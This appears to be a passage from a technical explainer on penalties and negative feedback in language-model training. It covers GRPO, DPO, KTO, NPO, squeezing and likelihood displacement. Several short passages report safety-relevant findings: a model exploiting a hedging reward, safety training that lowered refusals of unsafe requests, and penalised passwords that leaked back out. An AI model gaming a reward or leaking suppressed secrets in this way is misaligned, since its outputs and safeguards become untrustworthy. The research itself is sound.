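| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 |

Strýcová and Hsieh won the women's doubles together, but their scores as answers differ by 6.5. Farah won the men's doubles with Cabal but scored below Sock, who didn't win. With a tolerance of 3 and an eighth answer included, Skywork V1's discriminative ability on this request was 83.3% and its specificity was 25%.

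Differences like these become penalties during training. If a GRPO group contained these seven answers, the average score would be −12.4. The answers Cabal and Farah both score below that, so the update would make these two correct answers less likely.

Viswanathan and colleagues then ran four reward models on a part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark that has several correct answers per question. They treated two scores as tied if the gap between them was no more than a tenth of the spread of scores for that question. Skywork V1 reached a discriminative ability of 99.2% but a specificity of only 42.4%. The other three scored 93.3% to 98.1% for discriminative ability and 35.4% to 45.2% for specificity.

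These figures support part of the premise. The reward models almost always scored a good answer above a bad one, while many of the differences they found between equally good answers were spurious. But ranking a good answer above a bad one identifies both equally well, so the result doesn't show that models recognise bad answers better than good ones.

Nor does low specificity prove that a reward model would rank a competent answer above an excellent one. Suppose quality comes in whole-number levels, and each score equals the true level plus a random error of up to half a point in either direction. The scores would always put answers from different levels in the right order, yet two equally good answers would almost never get the same score. For neighbouring levels, and errors spread evenly over that range, Viswanathan and colleagues show that

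discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = 1 − (1 − ε)²

With a tolerance of 0.1, discriminative ability is 99.5% and specificity is 19%. A larger tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability, and the average of the two never exceeds 83%. Rounding each score to the nearest whole number would bring both to 100%.

The reward models' high accuracy also complicates Cheng's contrast between asking "which is better?" and asking "what is wrong?". These models were nearly always right when comparing answers of very different quality, while the judges of student comments had to assess each comment alone and usually missed the bad ones. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but a large difference in quality may be easier to detect when answers are compared side by side than when each is judged alone.

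### Ignoring small differences in score

With a real reward model, the boundaries between levels of quality are unknown, so simple rounding doesn't work. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate how uncertain each score is by scoring the answer four times, with a random 2% of the network's units switched off each time. They use the variation between runs to estimate the probability that two scores differ by less than a chosen amount. They put answers in the same cluster only if this probability is high enough for every pair in it, then assign the clusters whole-number rewards in order of their average scores.

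Clustering can remove a spurious difference between two similar scores, but it can't correct a score that is badly wrong. For Skywork V1, two answers could share a cluster only if their scores had at least an 80% probability of being within 10 points of each other. If each Wimbledon score had a standard deviation of 2, the probability would be 86% for Djokovic and Hsieh, which is enough to share a cluster. But Cabal and Farah would be grouped with the wrong answers, Sock and Hingis, because their scores are close.

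The benchmark results show the same trade-off.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, before and after clustering | Specificity, before and after clustering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% |

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether this matters in training by building reward models that mostly rewarded following instructions but also slightly rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". A language model trained on the raw scores learned to follow instructions, then got worse at it as it added more hedges to its answers. When asked a riddle, it replied that the answer was a casino, "possibly a nightclub or a bar but most likely a Casino". A model trained on clustered scores hedged less and kept more of its ability to follow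 instructions.

They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using each of the four ordinary reward models. Clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons on mathematics and instruction following, and made no clear difference in the other 14.

Much of the benefit of clustering came from limiting damage. On the MATH benchmark, the untrained model scored 47.2%. With a weak KL penalty, training on GRM's raw scores reduced this to 39.5%, while training on the clustered scores reduced it to 45.9%. With Skywork V2 and a stronger penalty, the model scored 51.6% without clustering and 33.4% with it, because one of the three runs went badly wrong. Those runs varied so much that the comparison counted as no clear difference.

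All the training runs used the same base model and the same algorithm, GRPO, which rewards some answers and penalises others. The results therefore support ignoring small differences in score, whether the training signal is positive or negative.

### The version of the premise that survives

The judges in these experiments recognised good outputs better than bad ones. Qwen3-4B approved more than 99% of its own correct solutions, and most judges of student comments approved over 96% of the valid ones, but they missed at least three-quarters of the bad work.

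A narrower claim is more plausible, namely that models can separate clearly good answers from clearly bad ones more reliably than they can rank the acceptable ones. If a checker rejects an answer only when it can identify a specific error, most of its rejections can also be correct, provided that bad answers are common.

That condition gets harder to meet as training makes wrong solutions rarer. If wrong solutions fell from half of the total to 1% and Qwen3-4B's error rates stayed the same, only 19% of its rejections would be correct. In practice, training also changes the error rates, and the direction depends on the method. Xu and colleagues found that GRPO training on CodeContests increased the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while their negative-only method reduced it from 20.7% to 16.6%.

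Sound unit tests never reject a correct program, however rare wrong ones become. A model acting as judge may do so, and before penalising what it rejects, a developer would need to run it on work known to be good and count the false alarms. This takes a large sample, because at Qwen3-4B's rate of one false alarm per 190 good solutions, a sample of fifty would probably produce none.

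## What a penalty does to the model's probabilities

A judge's rejection identifies an output to avoid, but not what the model will produce instead. When a penalty lowers the probability of one output, a short calculation shows which others become more likely. The correct answer can become more or less likely, depending on which wrong answer the developer penalises.

### How rewards and penalties change the logits

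Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Turkey is" and only four tokens are possible: Istanbul with a probability of 0.50, Ankara (the correct answer) with 0.30, Izmir with 0.15 and Bursa with 0.05. The Australia example lowered only one logit, but a real training step changes all of them, each in proportion to how strongly it affects the probability of the sampled token.

Let y be the sampled token and v any other token. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

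∂p(y)/∂z(y) = p(y) · (1 − p(y))

∂p(y)/∂z(v) = −p(y) · p(v)

A penalty subtracts these amounts, multiplied by a step size, from the logits, so the sampled token's logit falls and all the others rise. A reward adds them instead, with the opposite effect. Zhu and colleagues use these formulas to explain why penalties alone can improve a model.

With a step size of 1, penalising Istanbul lowers its logit by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It raises Ankara's by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, Izmir's by 0.075 and Bursa's by 0.025. The table shows the resulting probabilities, next to those from rewarding Ankara with the same step size.

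| Token | Before | After rewarding Ankara | After penalising Istanbul |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Istanbul (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Ankara (correct) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Izmir (wrong) | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Bursa (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Ankara gains about as much probability from the penalty as from the reward. The reward takes probability from all the other tokens, which would be a disadvantage if the question had several right answers. The penalty raises the probability of every token except the penalized one, including Izmir, which is wrong.

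The penalty also increases the probabilities of likelier tokens by a larger percentage. Among the other three tokens, Ankara's probability grows by 22%, Izmir's by 13% and Bursa's by 8%, because their logits rise too, and rise more for likelier tokens. If the three had shared Istanbul's lost probability in proportion to their existing probabilities, each would have grown by 18%.

### What penalties preserve

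Zhu and colleagues claim three advantages for penalties on the basis of these formulas.

A penalty has little effect on tokens the model is confident about. This matters because the penalty applies to every token in a wrong answer, including many harmless ones. If the model was 99% sure of the word "is" in "The capital of Turkey is", the penalty lowers that word's logit by only 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for Istanbul, which had a probability of 50%. The model therefore keeps its basic grammar. But the same formula applies to errors, so a model that was 99% sure of Istanbul would get an equally weak correction.

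A penalty also moves the freed probability mostly to outputs that were already fairly likely. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with an entropy bonus, a common way to keep outputs varied by rewarding the model for spreading probability more evenly. In the Turkey example, penalising Istanbul raises Ankara's logit six times as much as Bursa's, whereas an entropy bonus would raise Bursa's five times as much as Ankara's because Bursa is unlikely.

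Finally, when a model trains on its own samples, the updates against an error stop once the model no longer produces it. In practice, this isn't enough to keep long training runs stable. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline noticeably after hundreds of negative-only updates, and in *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026), LLaMA and Qwen models failed to learn when wrong answers scored −1 and right ones 0.

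### The squeezing effect

The derivation above penalises a token's probability. Many training methods penalise the logarithm of the probability instead, which divides the whole update by p(y). The sampled token's logit then falls by 1 − p(y), and every other token's logit rises by its own probability, p(v). Dividing by p(y) doubles the update for Istanbul and multiplies it by twenty for Bursa, which has a probability of 0.05.

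| Token | Before | After penalising Bursa's probability | After penalising Bursa's log-probability | After five log-probability penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Istanbul (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Ankara (correct) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Izmir (wrong) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Bursa (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A single log-probability penalty on the wrong answer Bursa lowers the probability of the correct answer, Ankara, and raises that of the most common mistake, Istanbul. Istanbul's probability rises by 0.08 while Bursa's falls by less than 0.04, so the rest of Istanbul's gain comes from Ankara and Izmir.

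Ren and Sutherland (2024) proved in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that, for a simplified model with a softmax output, a penalty always lowers the probability of the penalised output and always raises the probability of whichever other output was most likely. They named this the squeezing effect. The probabilities of the remaining outputs can rise or fall. They tend to fall more if the model was already concentrating its probability on a few outputs, or if the penalised output was already unlikely.

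For a small step, the formulas give an exact rule for the simple case. Another token v gains probability only if

p(v) + p(y) > Σᵢ p(i)²

The sum on the right is the chance that two independent samples from the model are the same token, which is 0.365 in the Turkey example. If the developer penalises Istanbul, every other token passes the test and gains probability. This always happens when the penalised token is the model's most likely one. If the developer penalises Bursa, Istanbul passes with 0.55 but Ankara narrowly fails with 0.35. Penalties are therefore safest when they target a model's most common mistakes and riskiest when they target very rare ones.

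Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used a fixed set of 5,000 pairs and several models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. As training went on, nearly every kind of answer they tracked became less likely, including the preferred answers. To find where the probability had gone, they measured the model's most likely token at each position. The total log-probability of these tokens rose by 50 over eight passes through the data, compared with a rise of 40 for the preferred answers during supervised fine-tuning. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest this may be why some models start repeating phrases after DPO.

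To fix this, they fine-tuned the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before running DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when the penalties began. This made the model slightly worse at first, but after four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers to the ordinary model's 69% of the time, and Claude 3 did 60% of the time. Many rejected answers in such datasets are reasonable, so the result may not carry over to clearly bad ones.

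The later paper *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing effect to the shape of the loss. Penalties make the model's errors grow fastest where the loss curves most sharply. A training method that avoids sharply curved regions reduces the squeezing.

### Why penalties on old data can wreck a model

The last column of the Turkey table shows a second problem. By the fifth penalty, the model almost never produces Bursa, but the penalty still pushes at nearly full strength, because 1 − p(y) approaches 1 as p(y) approaches zero. A log-probability has no lower bound, so penalties can keep lowering it indefinitely. Rewards, by contrast, fade as the rewarded output approaches certainty, because a log-probability can't rise above zero.

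This gives training a perverse incentive to keep suppressing wrong answers rather than raise the right one. Raising Ankara from 0.30 to certainty would improve its log-probability by 1.2. Making Bursa a hundred times less likely improves the penalty term by 4.6, and doing so again improves it by another 4.6. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, describe the unbounded penalty as a destructive force on the model's parameters that eventually produces degenerate behaviour. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts ordinary training, which minimises a well-defined loss with known convergence guarantees, with many penalties, which run the same procedure with the sign reversed.

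The danger is much smaller if the model generates fresh answers throughout training (on-policy training). After one penalty, the model would produce Bursa only 1.4% of the time, so it would rarely be penalized for that answer again. In off-policy training, the answers come from another source, such as an earlier version of the model. An old dataset contains the same rejected answers however unlikely they have become, so training on it can penalize them repeatedly. Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B off-policy on grade-school mathematics with plain rewards and penalties. Its accuracy fell substantially as it moved away from the model that had generated the data.

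The source of the answers also explains why the penalty looks so mild in the calculation by Zhu and colleagues. Their training runs, like GRPO, used the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. At the start of an update, penalising this ratio is equivalent to penalising the log-probability, so Bursa would get the harsh penalty if the model sampled it. But the model would sample Bursa only 5% of the time, so the push averaged over many samples is as gentle as the one in their formulas.

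Developers can stop training early, limit the KL divergence from the reference model, or weaken the penalty on an output as it becomes unlikely. Le Roux and colleagues argue that the first two methods work by partly ignoring the rejected answers, so the model also learns less from them.

### Likelihood displacement

A language model represents similar words and sentences in similar ways, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the others. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied a consequence of this called likelihood displacement, which can occur when training on preference pairs. The gap between the preferred and the rejected answer widens as intended, but the preferred answer becomes less likely. They call this benign if the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

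In one experiment, researchers trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model represents each word by two numbers, one for agreement and one for how ordinary the word is as a reply. "Yes" is (1, 1), "No" is (−1, 1) and "Never" is (−2, 0). A word's logit is the sum of its two numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in the model's internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves that state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (1, 1). This raises the logit of "Yes" but leaves that of "No" unchanged, because the two numbers for "No" cancel out.

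Suppose "No" starts at 60%, "Yes" at 30% and "Never" at 10%. A step of half that size takes "No" to 41%, "Yes" to 56% and "Never" to 3%. "No" is now more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has become the most likely answer. A step of the same size that penalized only the log-probability of "Never" would lower "No" further, to 30%.

The effect also appears in realistic training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests. The share of unsafe requests it refused instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They developed a score for how similarly the model represents the two answers in a pair. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than adding a reward for the preferred answer.

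This is somewhat reassuring for developers who want to remove clearly bad outputs, because a clearly bad answer often differs more from a good one than "Never" does from "No". But a bad answer can also match a good one except for a single fatal mistake.

### Correct steps inside wrong answers

In mathematics, wrong answers often contain many correct steps. GRPO penalises every token of a wrong answer equally, so it also penalises those steps. To measure the harm, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025, *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*) applied a single GRPO update to one question at a time, resetting the model each time, and checked whether the correct answers to that question had become more likely. For some questions the correct answers became only very slightly more likely, and for others they became less likely.

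When the researchers switched off the penalties, the log-probability of the correct answers rose several times as much on many questions. The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format.

Penalties can still do more good than harm. Training one of the models without them reduced average performance by 1.3%. Deng and colleagues got better results than with either full penalties or none by weakening the penalty on the tokens that most affected the correct answers.

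The problem can become much worse when a model uses tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. Between about steps 60 and 120 of one run, correct answers slowly became less likely even as rewards kept rising. Then the probability of correct answers dropped sharply, the updates grew uncontrollably and training collapsed.

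Part of the cause was again that correct and wrong answers shared steps. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer's search, so the penalties were discouraging good searches. As the probability of these searches fell, later penalties had a larger effect and lowered it further. The model eventually produced random, meaningless tokens. Limiting the fall in probability kept training stable and improved results over ordinary GRPO by 45% for a model with 3 billion parameters and by 37% for one with 7 billion.

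During the collapse, the distribution became more and more spread out, whereas the squeezing effect concentrates probability on the model's most likely output, so the collapse was not just squeezing on a larger scale. Both began with penalties on unlikely text, but a fix for one may not fix the other.

### Whether penalties reduce variety

Researchers disagree about whether penalties keep a model's answers varied. Zhu and colleagues argue that they do, because other plausible answers gain probability. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same formula but concludes that the most likely alternative gets most of the added probability, less likely but valid approaches get almost none, and the model stops exploring.

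Under the formula, a penalty can raise or lower entropy. According to *BAPO* (2025), penalising likely tokens generally spreads the distribution out, while penalising unlikely ones sharpens it. In the Turkey example, penalising Istanbul's probability raises entropy from 1.14 to 1.19, and penalising Bursa's log-probability instead lowers it from 1.14 to 0.99.

A model that trains on its own samples mostly produces likely tokens, which supports the optimistic view. The models that Zhu and colleagues trained only on negative feedback also kept their entropy close to the base model's. However, a long answer contains many tokens, and some will be unlikely even if the answer as a whole is typical.

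Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, blame squeezing for the limited range of problems that models learn to solve in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it every 100 steps on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Its pass@128 didn't rise steadily, even with more training questions. But GRPO's rewards for correct answers also concentrate probability, so this result doesn't show how much the penalties contributed.

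One remedy alternates reinforcement learning with training the model to imitate a sample of its own earlier answers, especially unlikely ones. For a smaller model, this raised pass@128 on one benchmark by 10 percentage points over GRPO, to 63.3%. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that training eliminates some rare tokens that open up useful lines of reasoning. Protecting these tokens, but not random noise, improved accuracy by 2.66 percentage points.

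### A penalty doesn't specify a replacement

The central weakness of penalties is that they make a bad answer less likely without specifying a better one. The probability it loses goes mostly to other answers that were already likely. A reward for an excellent answer makes that answer more likely even if the model rarely produces it.

If the developer applies a log-probability penalty with a step size of 1 to the wrong answer about the seasons, and the four answers behave like single tokens, the wrong answer falls from 40% to 22%. The sloppy answer rises from 30% to 41% and the competent one from 25% to 32%, but the excellent one rises only from 5.0% to 5.3%. It would have reached 6.5% if the other three answers had risen in proportion, as assumed in the earlier example. The excellent answer could still become likely eventually, but only if the developer also penalises the sloppy and competent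 ones, which requires the judge to make much finer distinctions.

There may also be far too many bad answers to penalise one by one. *ANCORA* (2026) compares an ideal update, which would push the model slightly away from every wrong answer, with GRPO's update, which uses only a few sampled answers. Suppose there are 10,000 possible answers and only one is right. The ideal update gives each wrong answer a weight of 1/10,000. GRPO with eight samples, seven of them wrong, gives each of those seven a weight of 1/8 and the other wrong answers no weight. Over many updates, the model learns to avoid the specific mistakes it has sampled rather than bad answers in general, and correct answers that resemble those mistakes can become less likely. Because a model represents similar answers similarly, some of the penalty spreads to related mistakes, but the developer doesn't control how far.

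Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested whether penalties move a model consistently towards any particular answers. They collected the fully trained model's answers to new prompts, then calculated whether each update at earlier stages of training made those answers more likely. In negative-only training, which they used to make models forget chosen information, the penalties made the final answers more likely throughout. With GRPO and a related method, the rewards made the final answers more likely, while the penalties mostly made them less likely. Wang and colleagues think the penalties may help in these methods by keeping the model exploring.

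Negative-only training can therefore move a model in a consistent direction, but not necessarily a good one. The test measured movement towards the model's own final outputs, so a model drifting steadily towards bland answers would also pass.

### Penalised text is still training text

Unlike filtering, a penalty requires the model to process the bad example, and the model may remember what it has learned to avoid.

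An experiment with Pythia-160M, a small language model, tested whether such knowledge could be recovered. The training data included 2,560 passwords, each with 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26. The model first learned to write random passwords after the word "regular". DPO then trained it to prefer random passwords to the 2,560 listed ones, with each listed password appearing 60 times. Finally, the model learned to produce 95% of the listed passwords after the word "reverse". The other 5% appeared only as text to avoid.

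After "reverse", the model still gave the tokens of those remaining passwords a probability 13% higher than chance, on average across eight runs. New random passwords, used as a control, stayed slightly below chance. The model had apparently learned something like a rule to write the passwords it normally avoids after this word, and applied it to passwords it had never been trained to produce.

The leak was small. Chance is 1 in 26 for each token, so a 13% increase raises the probability from 3.8% to 4.3%. Over 16 tokens, that makes a typical password about seven times as likely as it would be by chance, which is still far too unlikely for anyone to get it by asking. The 13% is also the peak during the final stage of training rather than the value at its end. The effect appeared only in some models, and it required freezing half of the network and keeping the share of never-produced passwords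 below 25%.

Even so, the experiment shows that a penalty isn't a safe way to delete information. Someone who can see the model's logits might also find a penalised secret by looking for tokens with unusually low probabilities. If a rejected output contains a private address, a working password or instructions for exploiting a security flaw, the developer should remove those details before using it as a negative example, or leave the example out.

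## Training methods that learn from rejected outputs

A developer can discard a rejected output, label it as bad or penalise it. Discarding is the safest option because the model never trains on the bad output, while penalising is the riskiest because lowering the probability of one bad output can raise the probability of others. Methods that penalise outputs differ mainly in how they weaken the penalty before it harms the model.

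### Discarding rejected outputs

Filtering requires a score for each document and a threshold. Training on a document x then maximises

log p(x) if R(x) > t, and 0 otherwise

where p(x) is the probability the model gives the document, R(x) is its score and t is the threshold. Rejection sampling applies the same rule to answers that the model itself has generated, usually with a stricter threshold. A developer who keeps only the best of 20 answers throws away 19, and some of those may be good.

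If training worked perfectly, filtering would remove the rejected outputs from the model's distribution and raise the probabilities of the rest in proportion, so the model would produce the same mix of answers that blocking lets through. Real training can fall well short of this, as it did when Mistral-7B was trained on correct science answers.

Filtering also removes whatever was useful in the rejected documents. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) compared two filters for pretraining data. A blocklist, which removes documents containing particular words, lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 68.0% to 62.2%, and lowered its maximum toxicity score only from 0.93 to 0.88. The other filter used a language model to estimate how likely each document was to lead to certain offensive statements. This more precise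 filter did better on both measures, with accuracy of 67.5% and maximum toxicity of 0.78.

### Labelling rejected outputs

Conditional training keeps the bad text but marks it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored every sentence or line of the training data and put a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of it. For segments x₁ to xₙ with markers c₁ to cₙ, training maximises

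log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

To generate text, the researchers prompted the model with the "good" marker. In the ideal case, this produces the same outputs as filtering at the same threshold, but the model has also learned from the bad text. For example, it can learn correct information about car engines from a rude forum post.

Conditional training teaches the model to write bad text after a "bad" marker, so anyone who can insert that marker can ask for such text. The method doesn't count as negative feedback, because it never directly lowers the probability of a bad output.

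Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with filtering, with a penalty method called unlikelihood training, and with two methods that weight each segment by its score. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to reduce three faults: toxic text, private information such as phone numbers, and violations of PEP 8, the style guide for Python code. To measure any loss of general ability, they calculated how far each model's output distribution was from that of GPT-3, a much more capable model.

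| Method | Toxicity | Private information | Code style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering | Second-largest reduction | Second-largest reduction, largest loss of ability | Largest reduction, largest loss of ability |
| Conditional training | Largest reduction | Largest reduction | Second-largest reduction |
| Unlikelihood training | Large reduction | Slight reduction | Slight reduction |

The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Filtering appears to worsen performance in the table, but the comparison with GPT-3 used there favours models trained in the ordinary way. On programming problems, Korbak and colleagues found that filtering was the only method that matched ordinary pretraining when models had 100 attempts at each problem.

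Unlikelihood training was the only one of the three methods to use penalties, and its results were erratic. It produced the model that best resisted prompts designed to elicit toxic text, but that model also became very poor at predicting the last word of a passage. The model trained to avoid private information was the most vulnerable to prompts designed to extract it. This difference may arise because toxic sentences contain words that are bad in most contexts, whereas a phone number consists of digits that are harmless elsewhere.

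Training and evaluation used the same automatic scorers, so some of the improvement may reflect their quirks. The models were also tiny by current standards. Even so, few other experiments compare discarding, labelling and penalising bad outputs on the same data.

Korbak and colleagues also tested when to introduce the feedback. Using it throughout pretraining worked at least as well as ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback, and sometimes far better. They concluded that teaching a model good behaviour from the start is more effective than training it to unlearn bad behaviour later.

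### Penalising single tokens

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the word sequences it wrote were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. For each unwanted token c, they added a term to the usual training loss:

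−log(1 − p(c))

The gradient of this term lowers the token's logit by p(c) times the step size. In the Turkey example, it would lower Istanbul's logit by 0.50 and Bursa's by 0.05, whereas a log-probability penalty would lower Bursa's by 0.95. Unlikelihood training therefore avoids the large penalties on unlikely tokens that cause much of the squeezing effect.

The unwanted tokens were all those that had already appeared in the text, except the correct next token. This requires no human judgement, but it is crude because it penalizes a word like "the" almost everywhere that another word comes next. The model keeps using "the" only because ordinary training raises its probability where it belongs. In another version, the model generated its own continuations and the penalty applied only to tokens in repeated phrases, which reduced repetition substantially in fewer than 1,500 updates.

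Unlikelihood training is suited to faults that a program can locate in particular tokens. A weak argument in an essay cannot be located this way, and penalising all the essay's tokens would penalise a lot of ordinary English.

### Penalising the worse answer in a pair

DPO and several later methods measure each answer against the reference model. Let

h(y) = log( p(y) / q(y) )

where p(y) is the trained model's probability for answer y and q(y) is the reference model's. At the start of training h is zero, and it becomes negative once an answer is less likely than it was under the reference model. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the DPO loss is

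−log σ( β·h(w) − β·h(l) )

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and β is a constant that the developer chooses. The update raises log p(w) and lowers log p(l), with both changes multiplied by σ(β·h(l) − β·h(w)). This weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap between the two answers widens, which eventually stops the penalty.

The weight depends only on the gap, so DPO can widen the gap while both answers become less likely. The weight also shrinks too late when the two answers are nearly identical. In *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) attribute DPO's instability on mathematics to this problem. Their example is a pair of solutions that differ in one digit, "3 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 5 = 7", where the model gives the right digit a probability of 80% and the wrong one 5%.

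Suppose the reference model gave both digits equal probability and β is 0.1, a common setting. The weight has then only fallen from 0.50 to 0.43, although the model has nearly solved the problem. For the weight to reach 0.1, the right digit would have to be about 3.5 billion times as likely as the wrong one. If the two answers differed at 50 tokens instead, a factor of about 1.55 at each would be enough. Raising β would fix this for the mathematics pairs but make DPO learn too little from pairs with less overlap.

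DPO also sometimes handles disagreement between annotators badly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *KTO* that the optimal DPO model can favour the answer that most annotators rejected. With β at 0.1 and annotators split 60 to 40, this happens if the reference model was more than about 58 times as likely to produce the minority's choice as the majority's. Such splits will be common in creative writing, where readers often disagree.

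### Learning from single labels

Pairs are expensive to collect, but many products already have buttons for thumbs up and thumbs down. KTO, the method that Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed, needs only such labels. Its name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Each example has a value:

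desirable output: v = λ_D · σ( β·(h(y) − z) )

undesirable output: v = λ_U · σ( β·(z − h(y)) )

Training maximises the average value. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable examples contribute to this average. The reference point z is an estimate of the model's KL divergence from the reference model.

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with KTO and with DPO on the same data. The KTO version scored 53.5% on grade-school mathematics, against 40.0% for the DPO version. KTO also outperformed DPO with Llama-7B after they discarded 90% of the desirable examples. This result does not show that KTO learns mostly from rejected outputs, because they raised the weight on each remaining desirable example to 13.33, so desirable examples still had a third more total weight than undesirable ones.

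They generally recommend giving desirable examples a total weight 1 to 1.5 times that of undesirable ones, because most benchmarks reward good outputs more than they punish bad ones. They suggest that the opposite balance may suit tasks such as preventing toxicity. Halving the weight on desirable examples lowered the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 30.5%, while doubling it lowered the score to 45.3%.

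KTO has the most effect on outputs for which h(y) is close to z, and almost no effect on those for which h(y) is far above or below z. This protects the model from mislabelled examples, but it can also leave serious errors uncorrected, because the penalty on a bad output is weak when the model has become far more likely than the reference model to produce it. *MR-Align* (2025) uses KTO to improve factual accuracy, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to language models that generate text by diffusion.

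Bidirectional Negative Feedback (BNF), the method that Mao and colleagues proposed, also uses single labels. It controls the penalty at each token. If the trained model gives a token in a rejected answer probability p and the reference model gave it q, the push on the token's logit is proportional to

p·(1 − q)/q if p is below q, and 1 − p otherwise

The loss pushes the token's probability down most strongly when the two models agree on it, and the push falls to zero as that probability approaches zero. Mao and colleagues report that BNF matched the best existing methods on open-ended questions and did less damage to reasoning ability. On one benchmark, their BNF model scored 1186 Elo points and the DPO version scored 1181, so the BNF model would be expected to win 50.7% of comparisons between the two.

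The labels in that experiment were only relative. A reward model scored five answers to each prompt, and the lowest-scoring one counted as rejected even if all five were good.

### Learning mainly from rejected outputs

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) needs no preferred answers at all. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, designed it for unlearning, which means making a model forget particular training data. They took the DPO loss and dropped the preferred answer, which leaves

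(2/β) · log( 1 + (p(y)/q(y))^β )

Differentiating this gives an ordinary log-probability penalty multiplied by the weight

W = 2·p(y)^β / ( p(y)^β + q(y)^β )

When the two models give the output the same probability, p equals q and the weight is 1. As the output becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, the numerator shrinks towards zero while the denominator stays above q(y)^β, so the penalty fades.

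The next table shows how strongly four kinds of penalty push down the logit of Bursa, which starts with a probability of 5% in the Turkey example. The starting model is also the reference model.

| Penalty | Bursa at 5% | At 2.5% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| BNF | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
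| NPO with β = 1 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| NPO with β = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

With β at 0.1, NPO barely reduces the weight on a single token as that token becomes less likely. It reduces the weight on a long answer much sooner, because small changes in the token probabilities multiply. If each token in a 100-token answer becomes 10% less likely, the weight on the whole answer falls from 1 to 0.52.

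This fading is a drawback for anyone who wants to remove bad outputs completely. If the reference model gave a wrong answer 40% of the time, NPO with β = 1 has lost more than four-fifths of its strength by the time the trained model gives that answer 4% of the time. To reduce it further, a developer has to replace the reference model with a newer copy and start again. The table also shows that BNF and NPO begin at full strength even on unlikely tokens, so they limit repeated penalties but not the squeezing caused by early ones.

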